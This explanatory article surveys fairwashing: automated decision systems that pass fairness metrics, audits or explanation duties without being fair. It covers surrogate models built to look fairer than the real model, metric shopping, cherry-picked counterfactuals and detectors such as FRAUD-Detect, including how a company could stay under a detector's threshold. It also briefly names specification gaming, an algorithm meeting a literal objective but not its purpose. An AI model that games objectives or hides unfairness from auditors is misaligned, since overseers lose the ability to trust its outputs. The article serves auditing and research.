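# Fairwashing: meeting fairness rules and rights requirements in form but not in substance

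## What is fairwashing, and how does passing a fairness test differ from being fair?

Fairwashing means promoting the false impression that an automated decision system respects a value such as fairness. Lenders, employers and courts use such systems to score borrowers, sort job applications and estimate who will reoffend. Regulators and researchers have responded with tests such as statistical comparisons between groups, audits and duties to explain a decision. A system can pass such a test and still be unfair to the people the test is meant to protect.

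Suppose a firm receives 100 job applications from a majority group and 50 from a minority group. In each group, one applicant in five could do the job well. The firm interviews 20 majority applicants and 10 minority applicants, so it passes a check on interview rates because the rate is 20% for both groups. But the firm read the majority applications carefully to pick out the 20 good applicants, and chose the minority applicants more or less at random.

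| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Able to do the job well | 20 | 10 |
| Invited to interview | 20 | 10 |
| Invited and able | 20 | 2 |

Suppose a firm interviews eight weak minority applicants, who are likely to do badly, and passes over eight stronger ones from the same group. It could still pass an audit that counts minority interviews. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), an early computer science paper on fair classification, reports second-hand that certain firms are audited this way and take less care to invite the strongest minority candidates. It also describes a more malicious version, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to build a case that the group is not worth its time.

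The firm in the table has achieved formal compliance, meaning it meets the requirement's stated test. It lacks substantive adherence, which would mean fulfilling the requirement's purpose, in this case giving capable people from both groups a real chance at the job.

### The word and its two senses

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines fairwashing as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values". The paper also gives a version limited to fairness, in which a company presents its models as fair "while it might not be so". Read literally, "might" also covers a company that advertises its model as fair without ever having found out whether it is.

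Aïvodji and colleagues describe a company that fears an audit of a model whose internal logic the auditor cannot see. The company builds a surrogate, a simple, readable model such as a short list of if-then rules, that gives the same answers as the real model in most cases. Many different surrogates can do this about equally well, and some treat the groups more evenly than the real model does. The company shows the auditor one of those. The researchers call this step rationalization, and their experiments on income and reoffending data showed that it can work. They also saw a legal opening for it, because European data protection law, as they read it, required explanations of important automated decisions but did not specify precisely what makes an explanation valid.

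A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), defined the word in a narrow technical sense, as the risk that someone explains an unfair model by a fairer one. The wide sense covers any compliance in form but not in substance, whether the false comfort comes from an explanation, a metric, an audit certificate or a human reviewer who approves everything. The interviewing firm fits only the wide sense, since it explained nothing to anyone. Even that stretches the original 2019 definition a little, because that definition involves someone promoting an impression, and a firm can meet a test without publicizing it.

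Fairwashing in the narrow sense is much easier to measure. A researcher who has both models can compute how unevenly each one treats the groups and compare the results. Finding fairwashing in the wide sense requires deciding what the requirement was meant to achieve, and people disagree about that.

### What the tests measure

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. With ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision and s for group membership, the condition is

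P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0).

The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the gap is 20 percentage points and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The two measures can make the same practice look quite different. Hiring rates of 5% and 3% also give a ratio of 0.6, but the gap is only two percentage points.

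Unlike those two measures, equalized odds depends on whether the people selected were suitable. It requires equal true positive rates across groups (the share of suitable people whom the system accepts) and equal false positive rates (the share of unsuitable people whom it accepts). The firm in the table meets neither requirement. It invited all 20 able majority applicants but only 2 of the 10 able minority applicants. It also invited none of the 80 less able majority applicants but 8 of the 40 less able minority applicants.

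Equalized odds comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which argues that demographic parity does not ensure fairness, as the table illustrates, and can forbid even a perfect predictor. If 40% of one group and 30% of another will repay a loan, a lender who approves exactly those people violates demographic parity but satisfies equalized odds, as a perfectly accurate predictor always does.

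Equalized odds depends on a record of who was suitable. If that record consists of past managers' ratings, the test won't detect any prejudice in them. According to Aïvodji and colleagues, demographic parity picks up bias from both the training data and the learning process, while equalized odds picks up only bias from the learning process. An organisation often cannot satisfy both tests at once, which gives it some room to choose between them.

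The best-known numerical threshold is the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The employer with rates of 30% and 50% has a ratio of 0.6, well below the threshold. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, part of the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), which enforces US law against discrimination at work. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small, or if special recruiting has produced an unusual pool of applicants.

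The exceptions matter because the ratio ignores sample size. Suppose a large employer accepts 5,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 4,200 of 10,000 from another. The ratio is 0.84, which passes, though chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of 800 people. A shop that hires three of five men and two of five women fails with a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman would make the rates equal.

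The result also depends on which stage of hiring is measured. Under the guidelines, the federal agencies look first at the whole selection process, the "bottom line". Suppose the firm in the table ends up hiring ten majority applicants and one minority applicant. The rates are then 10% and 2%, and the ratio is 0.2, so the test shows a large disparity over the whole process even though it showed none at the interview stage. But if the final totals balance, the agencies will not usually examine the individual stages, so a screening test that shuts out capable people may go unnoticed if a later stage offsets its effect on the totals.

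In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) trace the rule to Californian guidance from 1972 and report finding no official justification for the 80% figure. According to one recollection, it was a compromise between drafters who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%, and it spared officials from running statistical tests that they had no means to run. Federal agencies later described the rule as a way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies and explicitly said it was not a legal definition. Watkins and Chen conclude that failing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find discrimination. Fairness software toolkits nevertheless turned it into a metric called "disparate impact", with a cut-off of 0.8 and without the rule's exceptions.

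The rule's official standing is now in doubt. On October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent a final rule to the White House for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines, according to the National Law Review article *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Existing obligations generally remain until the new rule is published and takes effect, and it would not change the underlying statute.

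### Equal treatment and equal results

The choice of test reflects an older disagreement between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means applying the same rule to everyone and treating like cases alike. Substantive equality depends on how the rule affects people who start from different positions, and on whether they have a real chance under it.

Dwork and colleagues put the idea of treating like cases alike into mathematical form. They require that any two people who are similar for the task at hand have similar chances of each outcome. A public measure, which a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set, determines how similar two people are. The interviewing firm would fail this test because equally able applicants from the two groups had very different chances. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying such a measure is among the hardest parts of their proposal.

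They also show how a hostile company could pass the test of treating like cases alike. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. A lender replaces its ordinary advertisement for low scorers with an insulting one designed to drive customers away. Every low scorer sees the same advertisement, so like cases are treated alike, but the lender has driven away 90% of its minority customers and kept 90% of the others. The lender fails demographic parity, which the interviewing firm passed while failing to treat like cases alike. Only 10% of the minority see the ordinary advertisement, compared with 90% of the majority, an impact ratio of about 0.11.

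US employment law has a version of the same distinction. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face harms one group more than others, and it can be unlawful without proof of intent. The law firm Duane Morris illustrates both with criminal records in *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026). An employer that rejects a Black applicant for a conviction it overlooks in a white applicant commits disparate treatment. An employer that rejects everyone with a record treats all applicants alike, but if the policy excludes disproportionately many applicants of one race, the employer must show that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, a plaintiff can win by pointing to a less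 discriminatory alternative (National Law Review, *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding*, 2026).

So a poor impact ratio is grounds for a legal argument but does not settle it, and we can infer little about intent from a good one. The legal terms also match the philosophical ones only loosely. Disparate treatment is close to a breach of formal equality, but disparate impact law is far from requiring equal results, since a job-related test may lawfully produce unequal ones.

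Dwork and colleagues quote a passage according to which equality of opportunity requires that a person's well-being not depend on irrelevant characteristics, and philosophers differ mainly over which characteristics are irrelevant. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) describes demographic parity, equalized odds and other common fairness metrics as special cases of equality of opportunity. If that is right, anyone who picks a metric takes a moral position, often without stating it.

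### Three routes to the same numbers

The interviewing firm's figures, 20 invitations out of 100 and 10 out of 50, do not reveal how the firm arrived at them.

The firm may have been deliberately deceptive, knowing that it was neglecting minority applicants and arranging its interview list to satisfy anyone who counted them. A company also deceives deliberately when it shows an auditor a surrogate model that looks fairer than the one it uses.

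In other cases nobody lies, but the firm makes a self-serving choice among defensible options. Different methods of explaining the same decision often disagree, and *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group without justification and hides this by choosing a different explanation. That bank means to deceive, but a bank that simply preferred the most flattering explanation would leave much the same records. Statistics allow similar choices. Watkins and Chen note that to judge whether a Brooklyn fire service hires too few women, one could compare it with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. An employer who tries both and reports the more favourable result has said nothing false. Choosing metrics, groups or datasets in this way is called metric shopping.

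The remaining possibility involves no bad intent. The firm might instruct a learning algorithm to make as few mistakes as possible while inviting equal shares of both groups. If most of its past employees came from the majority, the algorithm may rank majority applicants well but minority applicants hardly better than chance. It would then fill the ten minority places almost at random. The same can happen without software. Dwork and colleagues imagine an organisation that looks for talent among economists, unaware that in one group's culture the most talented people go into science and engineering. The organisation maintains perfect parity but overlooks that group's most talented people.

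Artificial intelligence researchers call the algorithm's behaviour specification gaming, which means meeting an objective as literally stated without achieving its purpose. The term does not imply an intention to cheat, only that what somebody asked for differed from what they wanted.

How the unfairness arose makes no difference to the eight capable applicants who never got an interview, but it matters a great deal for assigning blame. A deceiver is responsible for the lie as well as the harm, and disparate treatment requires intent. If an algorithm was given a badly chosen target and met it, the fault lies with whoever chose the target or failed to check the result, and disparate impact is the more natural claim. The US federal government is retreating from disparate impact claims. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines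 conflict with the statute, though its opinion binds no court, and the EEOC now gives priority to intentional discrimination. Private plaintiffs and state regulators can still sue over effects alone. Blame is harder to assign for self-serving choice because each option was defensible on its own. The fault lies in choosing an option for its result and not disclosing the others.

Auditors also need different methods to detect each of these problems. A company that intends to deceive prepares what the auditor will see, so a clean result is weak evidence unless the auditor can examine something the company did not prepare. Metric shopping leaves behind discarded analyses, which an auditor can request. The auditor can also insist on fixing the metric before anyone sees the results. When an algorithm has met the wrong target, no one has hidden anything, and a second measurement may be enough to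 expose the problem. In the hiring case, independent readers could rescore all 150 applications and find that the firm invited every able majority applicant but only one in five of the able minority applicants.

All of this depends on records of each applicant's group. The National Law Review points out that the same statistics can support either legal theory, because a large disparity that an employer cannot explain is also circumstantial evidence of intent. But a separate EEOC proposal, not yet open for public comment, would drop the guidelines' requirement to keep selection data by race, sex and ethnicity. The National Law Review warns that this change and the planned end of the agency's annual workforce reports could together remove the main federal requirement to collect such data from applicants, though some state and local rules would remain.

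## How can an explanation make an unfair model look fair, and can that be detected?

Fairwashing in the narrow sense relies on a surrogate that looks fairer than the real model. The real model is usually a black box, meaning outsiders can see its answers but not how it reaches them. To build a surrogate, a bank can record the black box's answers to a set of real loan applications and fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to those answers.

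### Why one model has many explanations

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same answer as the model it explains:

fidelity = (cases where the two answers agree) / (all cases).

A handful of rules can rarely reproduce a complicated model exactly, so an auditor who wants a readable explanation has to accept a fidelity (rate of agreement with the model) below 1. More than one explanation can then be acceptable. Two surrogates that each agree with the model on 90% of cases can disagree with each other on up to 20%, because they may be wrong about different people.

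A Rashomon set is a set of models that perform almost equally well. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar calculation for ordinary prediction. If the best model is wrong in 25% of cases, a model that is almost as accurate can disagree with it in up to about half of all cases. Group selection rates are totals of individual predictions, so models with nearly equal accuracy can treat groups very differently.

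Suppose an employer's black box screens 500 men and 500 women. It selects 300 men (60%) and 200 women (40%), a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points. The employer explains the black box with a surrogate that rejects 50 of the selected men and accepts 50 of the rejected women. The surrogate selects 250 men and 250 women, so its gap is zero. It agrees with the black box on 900 of the 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 0.90.

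With two groups of equal size, a gap of D can always be closed by changing the answers for a share D of one group, or by splitting the same number of changes between the two groups. Either way, the disagreement rate is D/2 of all applicants, which is 10% in this example.

A gap is even easier to hide when one group is small. If women are only 10% of applicants, a surrogate can close the same 20-point gap by changing the answers for a fifth of the women, or 2% of all applicants. Its fidelity could then be as high as 0.98. Requiring high overall fidelity therefore protects small groups the least.

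These figures are the minimum loss of fidelity. A real surrogate usually loses more, because it consists of simple rules and cannot change only the answers that would close the gap. Experiments are needed to measure how steep this trade-off between fidelity and unfairness is on real data.

### How much unfairness a surrogate can hide

Aïvodji and colleagues measured the trade-off in 2019 on two datasets. Adult Income contains records of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. ProPublica Recidivism contains 6,167 records of offenders in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. They trained a black box on part of each dataset and explained its answers for a separate part, which they called the suing group because they imagined the people in it complaining of unfair decisions and demanding an explanation.

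For each dataset, a search program produced hundreds of short rule lists. The researchers kept the lists whose gap was at most half the black box's and chose from these the one with the highest fidelity.

| | Black box's gap | Surrogate's gap | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (by sex) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| ProPublica Recidivism (by race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

The Adult Income result is more worrying, because an auditor could easily accept a short explanation that matches the black box nine times out of ten. The ProPublica surrogate was wrong about the black box for one person in four, so an auditor who required a fidelity of 0.9 would have rejected it. Making the surrogate look fair need not have caused so much error, since by the arithmetic above, a surrogate can remove 0.09 from a gap by changing at most 4.5% of answers. Much of the remaining error probably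 comes from reducing a complicated model to a few rules.

The researchers then ran FairML, a tool that ranks a model's inputs by their influence on its outputs. In Adult Income, being male was the second most influential input to the black box but the least influential in the surrogate. In ProPublica Recidivism, being white ranked fifth in the black box and thirteenth in the surrogate. An auditor who ran FairML on the surrogate instead of the black box would have been falsely reassured.

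Explanations of individual decisions were even easier to manipulate. A surrogate for a single decision has to match the black box for only one person, so its fidelity is either 1 or 0. The researchers looked at 2,634 women in Adult Income whom the black box had rejected. Among people similar to these women, the black box treated the sexes unequally. For every one of the women, the researchers found a rule list that also rejected her but showed no gap between the sexes among the people most like her. For each of 285 black people in the ProPublica data, they found an explanation that also gave the same decision as the black box but was at most half as unfair.

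In these experiments, the rule lists also fitted the suing group slightly better than they fitted other people. An auditor might therefore detect the manipulation by testing an explanation on people the company had not known about and looking for a fall in fidelity.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested in 2021 whether low fidelity exposes a manipulated surrogate and found that it mostly does not. They used four datasets, four kinds of black box, three kinds of surrogate and four measures of fairness. Surrogates based on logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, could be less than half as unfair as the black box and still have a fidelity above 0.92 on Adult Income, 0.96 on bank marketing data, 0.90 on credit card data and 0.81 on the Florida data. Surrogates built without any attempt to look fair had similar fidelities, so checking fidelity would not have revealed the manipulation.

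Some of the four results are more impressive than others. On the credit card data, the black boxes had demographic parity gaps of only two or three points, so there was little unfairness to hide. The Florida data are a harder test because the gaps were 24 to 28 points, and the surrogates that made those black boxes look fairer were also the least faithful.

When the researchers applied these surrogates to new people, fidelity and unfairness stayed close to their values in the suing group. Only a minority of the manipulated explanations lost enough fidelity to arouse suspicion. A company could therefore reuse one explanation that makes its model look fair to answer later complaints.

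The explanations often fit other models too. On Adult Income, the researchers built a surrogate to explain a neural network while keeping the surrogate's false positive rates for men and women within five percentage points of each other. Its fidelity was 95% for the neural network and 93% to 95% for three other kinds of model. Transfer failed for some other combinations. It is unsurprising that explanations often transfer, since models trained for the same task on the same data tend to agree in most cases. But this means an auditor cannot count on a model update to expose an old explanation as false.

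### Why the kind of error matters

Even an honest surrogate usually makes an unfair model look somewhat fairer. Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues proved this in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022) using two error measures. Let T be the share of the people accepted by the black box whom the surrogate also accepts, and F the share of the people rejected by the black box whom the surrogate accepts. Both resemble the rates used in equalized odds, but they compare the surrogate's decisions with the black box's rather than with who was actually suitable.

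If the black box selects a share p of a group, the surrogate selects

T × p + F × (1 − p).

When T and F are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

surrogate's gap = (T − F) × black box's gap.

A perfect surrogate has T = 1 and F = 0, so it shows the whole gap. Ordinary mistakes make T − F smaller than 1 and shrink the gap the surrogate shows, even if nobody intended it. If an honestly built surrogate of the employer's model had T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 for both sexes, it would show a gap of 16 points instead of 20.

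This unintended shrinkage is larger when the black box is more unfair. A fair model has no gap to shrink, but at the same error rates a gap of 40 points would shrink by 8. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate fairwashing while the black box is unfair. They count any explanation fairer than the model as fairwashing, even if nobody meant to deceive. An auditor therefore cannot treat a difference between the model's gap and the explanation's gap as proof of cheating.

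The honest surrogate and the flattering one from the worked example are equally faithful overall:

| | Honest surrogate | Flattering surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected, of 500 | 290 | 250 |
| Women selected, of 500 | 210 | 250 |
| Gap | 16 points | 0 |
| Overall fidelity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fidelity among men | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fidelity among women | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Selected men whom it rejects | 30 of 300 | 50 of 300 |
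| Rejected men whom it accepts | 20 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Selected women whom it rejects | 20 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Rejected women whom it accepts | 30 of 300 | 50 of 300 |

Each surrogate is wrong about 50 men and 50 women, so calculating fidelity separately for men and women does not tell them apart either, but comparing the types of error does. The honest surrogate wrongly rejects 10% of selected people and wrongly accepts 10% of rejected people, whatever their sex. The flattering surrogate wrongly rejects only men and wrongly accepts only women.

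When T and F differ between the groups, the proof splits the hidden part of the gap into an innocent portion and a portion due to those differences. For the employer, with m for men and w for women, the formula is

hidden gap = D × (1 + F_w − T_w) − (F_m − F_w) × (1 − p_m) − (T_m − T_w) × p_m.

Here D is the black box's gap of 0.20, and p_m is the share of men it selects, 0.60. The flattering surrogate has T = 0.83 and F = 0 for men, and T = 1 and F = 0.17 for women. The first term is about 0.03, and the other two add up to about 0.17. If the surrogate's errors had fallen equally on both sexes, they would have hidden only about 3 of the 20 percentage points.

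### FRAUD-Detect and its limits

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues turned this into a test called FRAUD-Detect. The auditor collects the data of people who have complained and the decisions they received, then runs the same cases through the surrogate. For each group, the auditor calculates T, F and their complements. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one group's rates are from the other's. It is zero for the honest surrogate in the table, and the auditor flags any surrogate whose divergence exceeds a chosen threshold.

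FRAUD-Detect needs no access to the black box, because the complainants already have its decisions. Comparing selection rates among complainants would reveal little about applicants in general, since people who complain are mostly people who were refused. FRAUD-Detect examines accepted and rejected people separately, so an excess of rejected people in the sample affects it less. It requires each person's group and enough accepted people to calculate T.

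The researchers tested the method on three datasets, with four kinds of black box and two kinds of surrogate. The divergence rose as they forced surrogates to look fairer, and in some cases it was more than 0.6 higher for a manipulated surrogate than for an honest one. On the Florida data, when they halved the gap shown by decision trees explaining one of the black boxes, the divergence quadrupled.

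The size of the increase varied with the dataset and the black box, so a threshold that suits one company may be wrong for another. With small samples, an honest surrogate could also exceed a strict threshold by chance. If a black box accepted only eight of the women who complained, one mistake about them changes T by 12.5 percentage points.

A company that knows about the test can also try to keep its divergence below the threshold. For one black box with a gap of 21.4 points on the Florida data, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues found that a surrogate could show no gap and still pass at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that could pass had a gap of 10.7 points.

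These figures don't fully support the paper's description of its detector as robust to an informed adversary. A strict threshold limits how much a company can hide, but the company in this example could still conceal half of its gap. A stricter threshold would reduce that further but lead to more false accusations.

Aïvodji and colleagues proposed a different safeguard in 2021, which was to calculate the full range of unfairness among high-fidelity explanations. For the employer with a 20-point gap, surrogates with a fidelity of 0.90 could in principle show any gap from 0 to 40 points, because differing from the model on 10% of decisions can be enough to close the gap or double it. At a fidelity of 0.98, the range would narrow to between 16 and 24 points. An auditor who saw only one surrogate with no gap might clear the employer, but seeing the range of 0 to 40 as well would show the auditor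 that the surrogate was almost worthless as evidence of fairness.

In the researchers' experiments, the range was wider on Adult Income than on the Florida data, which fits the finding that gaps in Adult Income were easier to hide. The range measures how easily a company could deceive but cannot establish that it did. Calculating it also requires the black box's real answers, which an auditor could use to measure unfairness directly. Its main use is to show regulators when they should not accept a surrogate as evidence.

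### Can auditors write the explanations themselves?

An obvious remedy is for the auditor to build the surrogate. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) suggests that this is becoming quick and easy. A language model built surrogates of 32 clinical models using only their outputs in response to queries, with a median run time of 16 minutes. Its surrogates fitted better than an analyst's for 28 of the models, and the fit was poorest for neural networks. But nobody in this test was trying to disguise a model, so it doesn't show how well the method resists deception.

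An outside auditor lacks the company's motive to make a model look fair, but can still arrive at more than one explanation of it. The news organisation The Markup audited Amazon's product recommendations, and *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports a replication that used several imitation models of Amazon's system. A standard explanation tool ranked the inputs differently depending on which imitation model it was applied to, so two careful auditors could reach different conclusions about the same system just by choosing different imitation models. The paper's own method needs no imitation model and gave a single ranking, which highlighted the importance of whether Amazon itself sold the product. A consistent ranking could still be wrong.

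### Choosing what to tell one applicant

People refused a loan usually want to know about their own case. A common answer is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Many such changes may exist for the same person.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a fictional loan applicant, Alice. Her lender truthfully tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender has said that it prefers explanations with as few changes as possible, so by its own rule it should have told her about the effect of her sex. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked when the provider's real ranking puts another available explanation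 above it.

An auditor can sometimes catch this by repeating the procedure. In one experiment on the Adult Income dataset, the provider claimed to choose the explanations closest to each person's real circumstances, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor had the full code and found better explanations that the provider had left out.

The result was different when the provider claimed to choose the explanations with the fewest changes. An auditor who checked only the first ten cases would have found every explanation consistent with that claim, but among the first 100 cases, eight were inconsistent with it. Many explanations tied for the fewest changes, so the provider could usually find a harmless one among them.

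Detecting manipulation is even harder when the auditor does not know every setting. Programs that generate counterfactuals often search at random, so a different starting point can produce a different explanation. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any characteristic and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average. An auditor looking for explanations of visibly lower quality would have missed the cherry-picking in those pairs.

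Even a perfect replication proves only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanation. The company may have tried many procedures and disclosed the one whose results it liked. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators or industry bodies decide how to rank explanations, which method to use and which random starting points to allow before anyone sees the results. Such rules would also stop a company from inventing a respectable-looking preference afterwards to justify what it had told Alice.

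Feature-attribution explanations, which score how much each input contributed to a decision, can also mislead by making harmless inputs look important when a protected characteristic determined the decision. These explanations often conflict even when no one is trying to mislead. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four standard tools to one prediction that a patient had diabetes. One tool scored the patient's body mass index as evidence for diabetes, and another scored it as evidence against.

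Rawal and colleagues propose a check called AXE, which tests whether the inputs that an explanation presents as important help to predict the model's answers. Suppose a bank's model approves men and refuses women, but the explanation for an applicant's result gives length of employment as the main reason. The auditor finds the people whose length of employment is closest to the applicant's and uses the model's decisions about them to predict the applicant's result. That group will contain both men and women, and therefore both approvals and refusals, so the prediction is unreliable. If the auditor matches people by sex instead, the prediction is almost always right.

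AXE ranked the true explanation above the false one in tests on all ten manipulated models from lending and criminal justice. The true explanations scored between 0.955 and 1, and the false ones between 0.68 and 0.765. Two older measures, which artificially change a person's details and record how the model's answer changes, failed in three and seven of the ten cases. The manipulation had targeted explanation tools that work in much the same way as these measures. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the AXE test and also finds that the true explanations always score higher.

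These conditions favoured AXE. Each manipulated model based its decisions on the protected characteristic alone, so the true explanation could predict nearly every decision. If a lender relied mainly on income and gave a little weight to sex, the influence of sex would be much harder to detect. The researchers also had the true explanation to compare with the false one. An auditor with only the company's explanation and its score of 0.75 would not know whether the explanation was false or merely incomplete.

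*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a proof that useful explanations of individual decisions cannot exist for arbitrarily complex models, even when the provider is honest and the explanations are calculated without error. If a model can behave in any way at all, knowing what drove its answer in one case need not tell the applicant anything she can act on. The proof does not rule out useful explanations for simpler models.

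### Using a model that people can read

Some researchers conclude that companies should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Hinns and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that inherently interpretable models avoid both the opacity of black boxes and the manipulation of their explanations. People can read the actual rules that such a model uses to make decisions, so there is no separate surrogate to make it look fairer.

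Langlade and colleagues give an example of a points table that predicts whether credit card customers will default. It adds 5 points for each of two recorded payment delays and 2 points for each of several other characteristics, including being female. It predicts default when the total exceeds 10. A man with only the two delays scores 10, so the model predicts that he will pay. A woman with the same record scores 12, so the model predicts that she will default.

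Anyone who reads the table can see that the model penalises women. A test that compares group rates could easily miss this, because the model predicts default for women only 4.6 percentage points more often than for men.

Restricting companies to simple models also makes some false explanations detectable. Hinns and colleagues note that retail banks have long used linear scorecards, in which each input pushes the score in the same direction for everyone. If a bank using one told one customer that a higher income would have helped and another that it would have hurt, the two explanations could not both come from the same scorecard, though a more flexible model could produce both. Neither EU data protection law nor the EU's AI Act restricts companies to simple models, so a regulator could not always rely on this check.

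Readable models have drawbacks. Langlade and colleagues found that strict limits on a model's size narrow the available combinations of accuracy and fairness, and may disproportionately harm particular subgroups. If a model can use only five characteristics, the ones that matter most for a small group may be left out. Some companies would also have to publish rules they regard as trade secrets. Replacing a black box with a readable model may reduce accuracy, though how much will vary from task to task.

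A readable model can also be unfair in ways that are hard to see. If the bank deleted the two points for being female, the table might still contain another characteristic that is much more common among women, and a reader would recognise the effect only if they knew that. Langlade and colleagues found readable models that ranged from highly favourable to significantly unfavourable to a protected group, all within one percentage point of the best training accuracy for their type. A company required to use a readable model could therefore still pick one that served its interests.

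The same range could help someone who challenges the company. Langlade and colleagues can calculate the fairest model of a given type that meets a chosen standard of accuracy. If an employer defended a discriminatory screening model as a business necessity, this calculation could show whether a fairer model of the same type would have performed about as well. The result would hold only for the chosen dataset, fairness measure and type of model.

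## How much do the choice of metric, groups and data decide whether a system passes?

Whoever chooses the fairness metric, the groups to compare and the data can often decide whether a system passes, even when its rules are public. The best-known dispute over metrics concerns COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend and helps courts decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS uses more than 100 factors, but race is not one of them. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more likely than white people to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

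Both statements can be true at once. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) explains that COMPAS could not have met both standards, because the overall reoffending rate was higher among Black defendants.

### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Suppose two groups, A and B, each contain 300 defendants. In group A, 150 people go on to reoffend, and in group B, 90 do, so the groups' base rates (the share who reoffend) are 50% and 30%. Three vendors each sell a tool that flags some defendants as high risk. The first figure in each cell is for group A and the second for group B.

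| | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Vendor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants flagged | 50%, 17% | 50%, 38% | 40%, 40% |
| Flagged defendants who reoffend | 80%, 80% | 80%, 63% | 83%, 63% |
| Unflagged defendants who reoffend | 20%, 20% | 20%, 10% | 28%, 8% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 20%, 5% | 20%, 20% | 13%, 21% |
| Reoffenders not flagged | 20%, 56% | 20%, 20% | 33%, 17% |

Vendor 1 can say, as Northpointe did, that its verdicts mean the same thing in both groups. Vendor 2 can claim equalized odds because it makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups, so it would have escaped ProPublica's criticism. Vendor 3 can claim demographic parity because it flags equal shares of both groups. All three claims are true, but a critic could truthfully attack each tool on the other two counts. Accuracy is no basis for choosing between Vendors 1 and 2, since both judge 80% of each group correctly.

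Vendor 2 has equal error rates, but as a result its flags are weaker evidence against people in group B. Only 63% of the people it flags in that group reoffend, compared with 80% in group A. Meding and Hagendorff make a similar point about COMPAS. To satisfy ProPublica's standard, the program would have had to give white defendants systematically higher scores, and those defendants could have complained about that.

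The conflict follows from arithmetic. For one group, let b be the base rate, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags is then

b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × c.

Suppose that in both groups, 80% of the people the tool flags reoffend, and the tool flags 80% of those who reoffend. It then wrongly flags 20% of the non-reoffenders in group A but only 8.6% of those in group B. When the first two percentages are the same in both groups, the rates of wrongful flags can be equal only if the groups reoffend at the same rate, the tool's flags are never wrong, or it flags nobody.

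Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg and colleagues had proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Kleinberg's team showed that if a score is calibrated, the average score of reoffenders, non-reoffenders or both must differ between the two groups, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

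Meding and Hagendorff describe the conflict as one between demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity (Vendor 1's standard), and say that at most two of the three can hold. But when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool whose flags carry any information can meet only one of them exactly, if predictive parity covers unflagged people as well as flagged ones.

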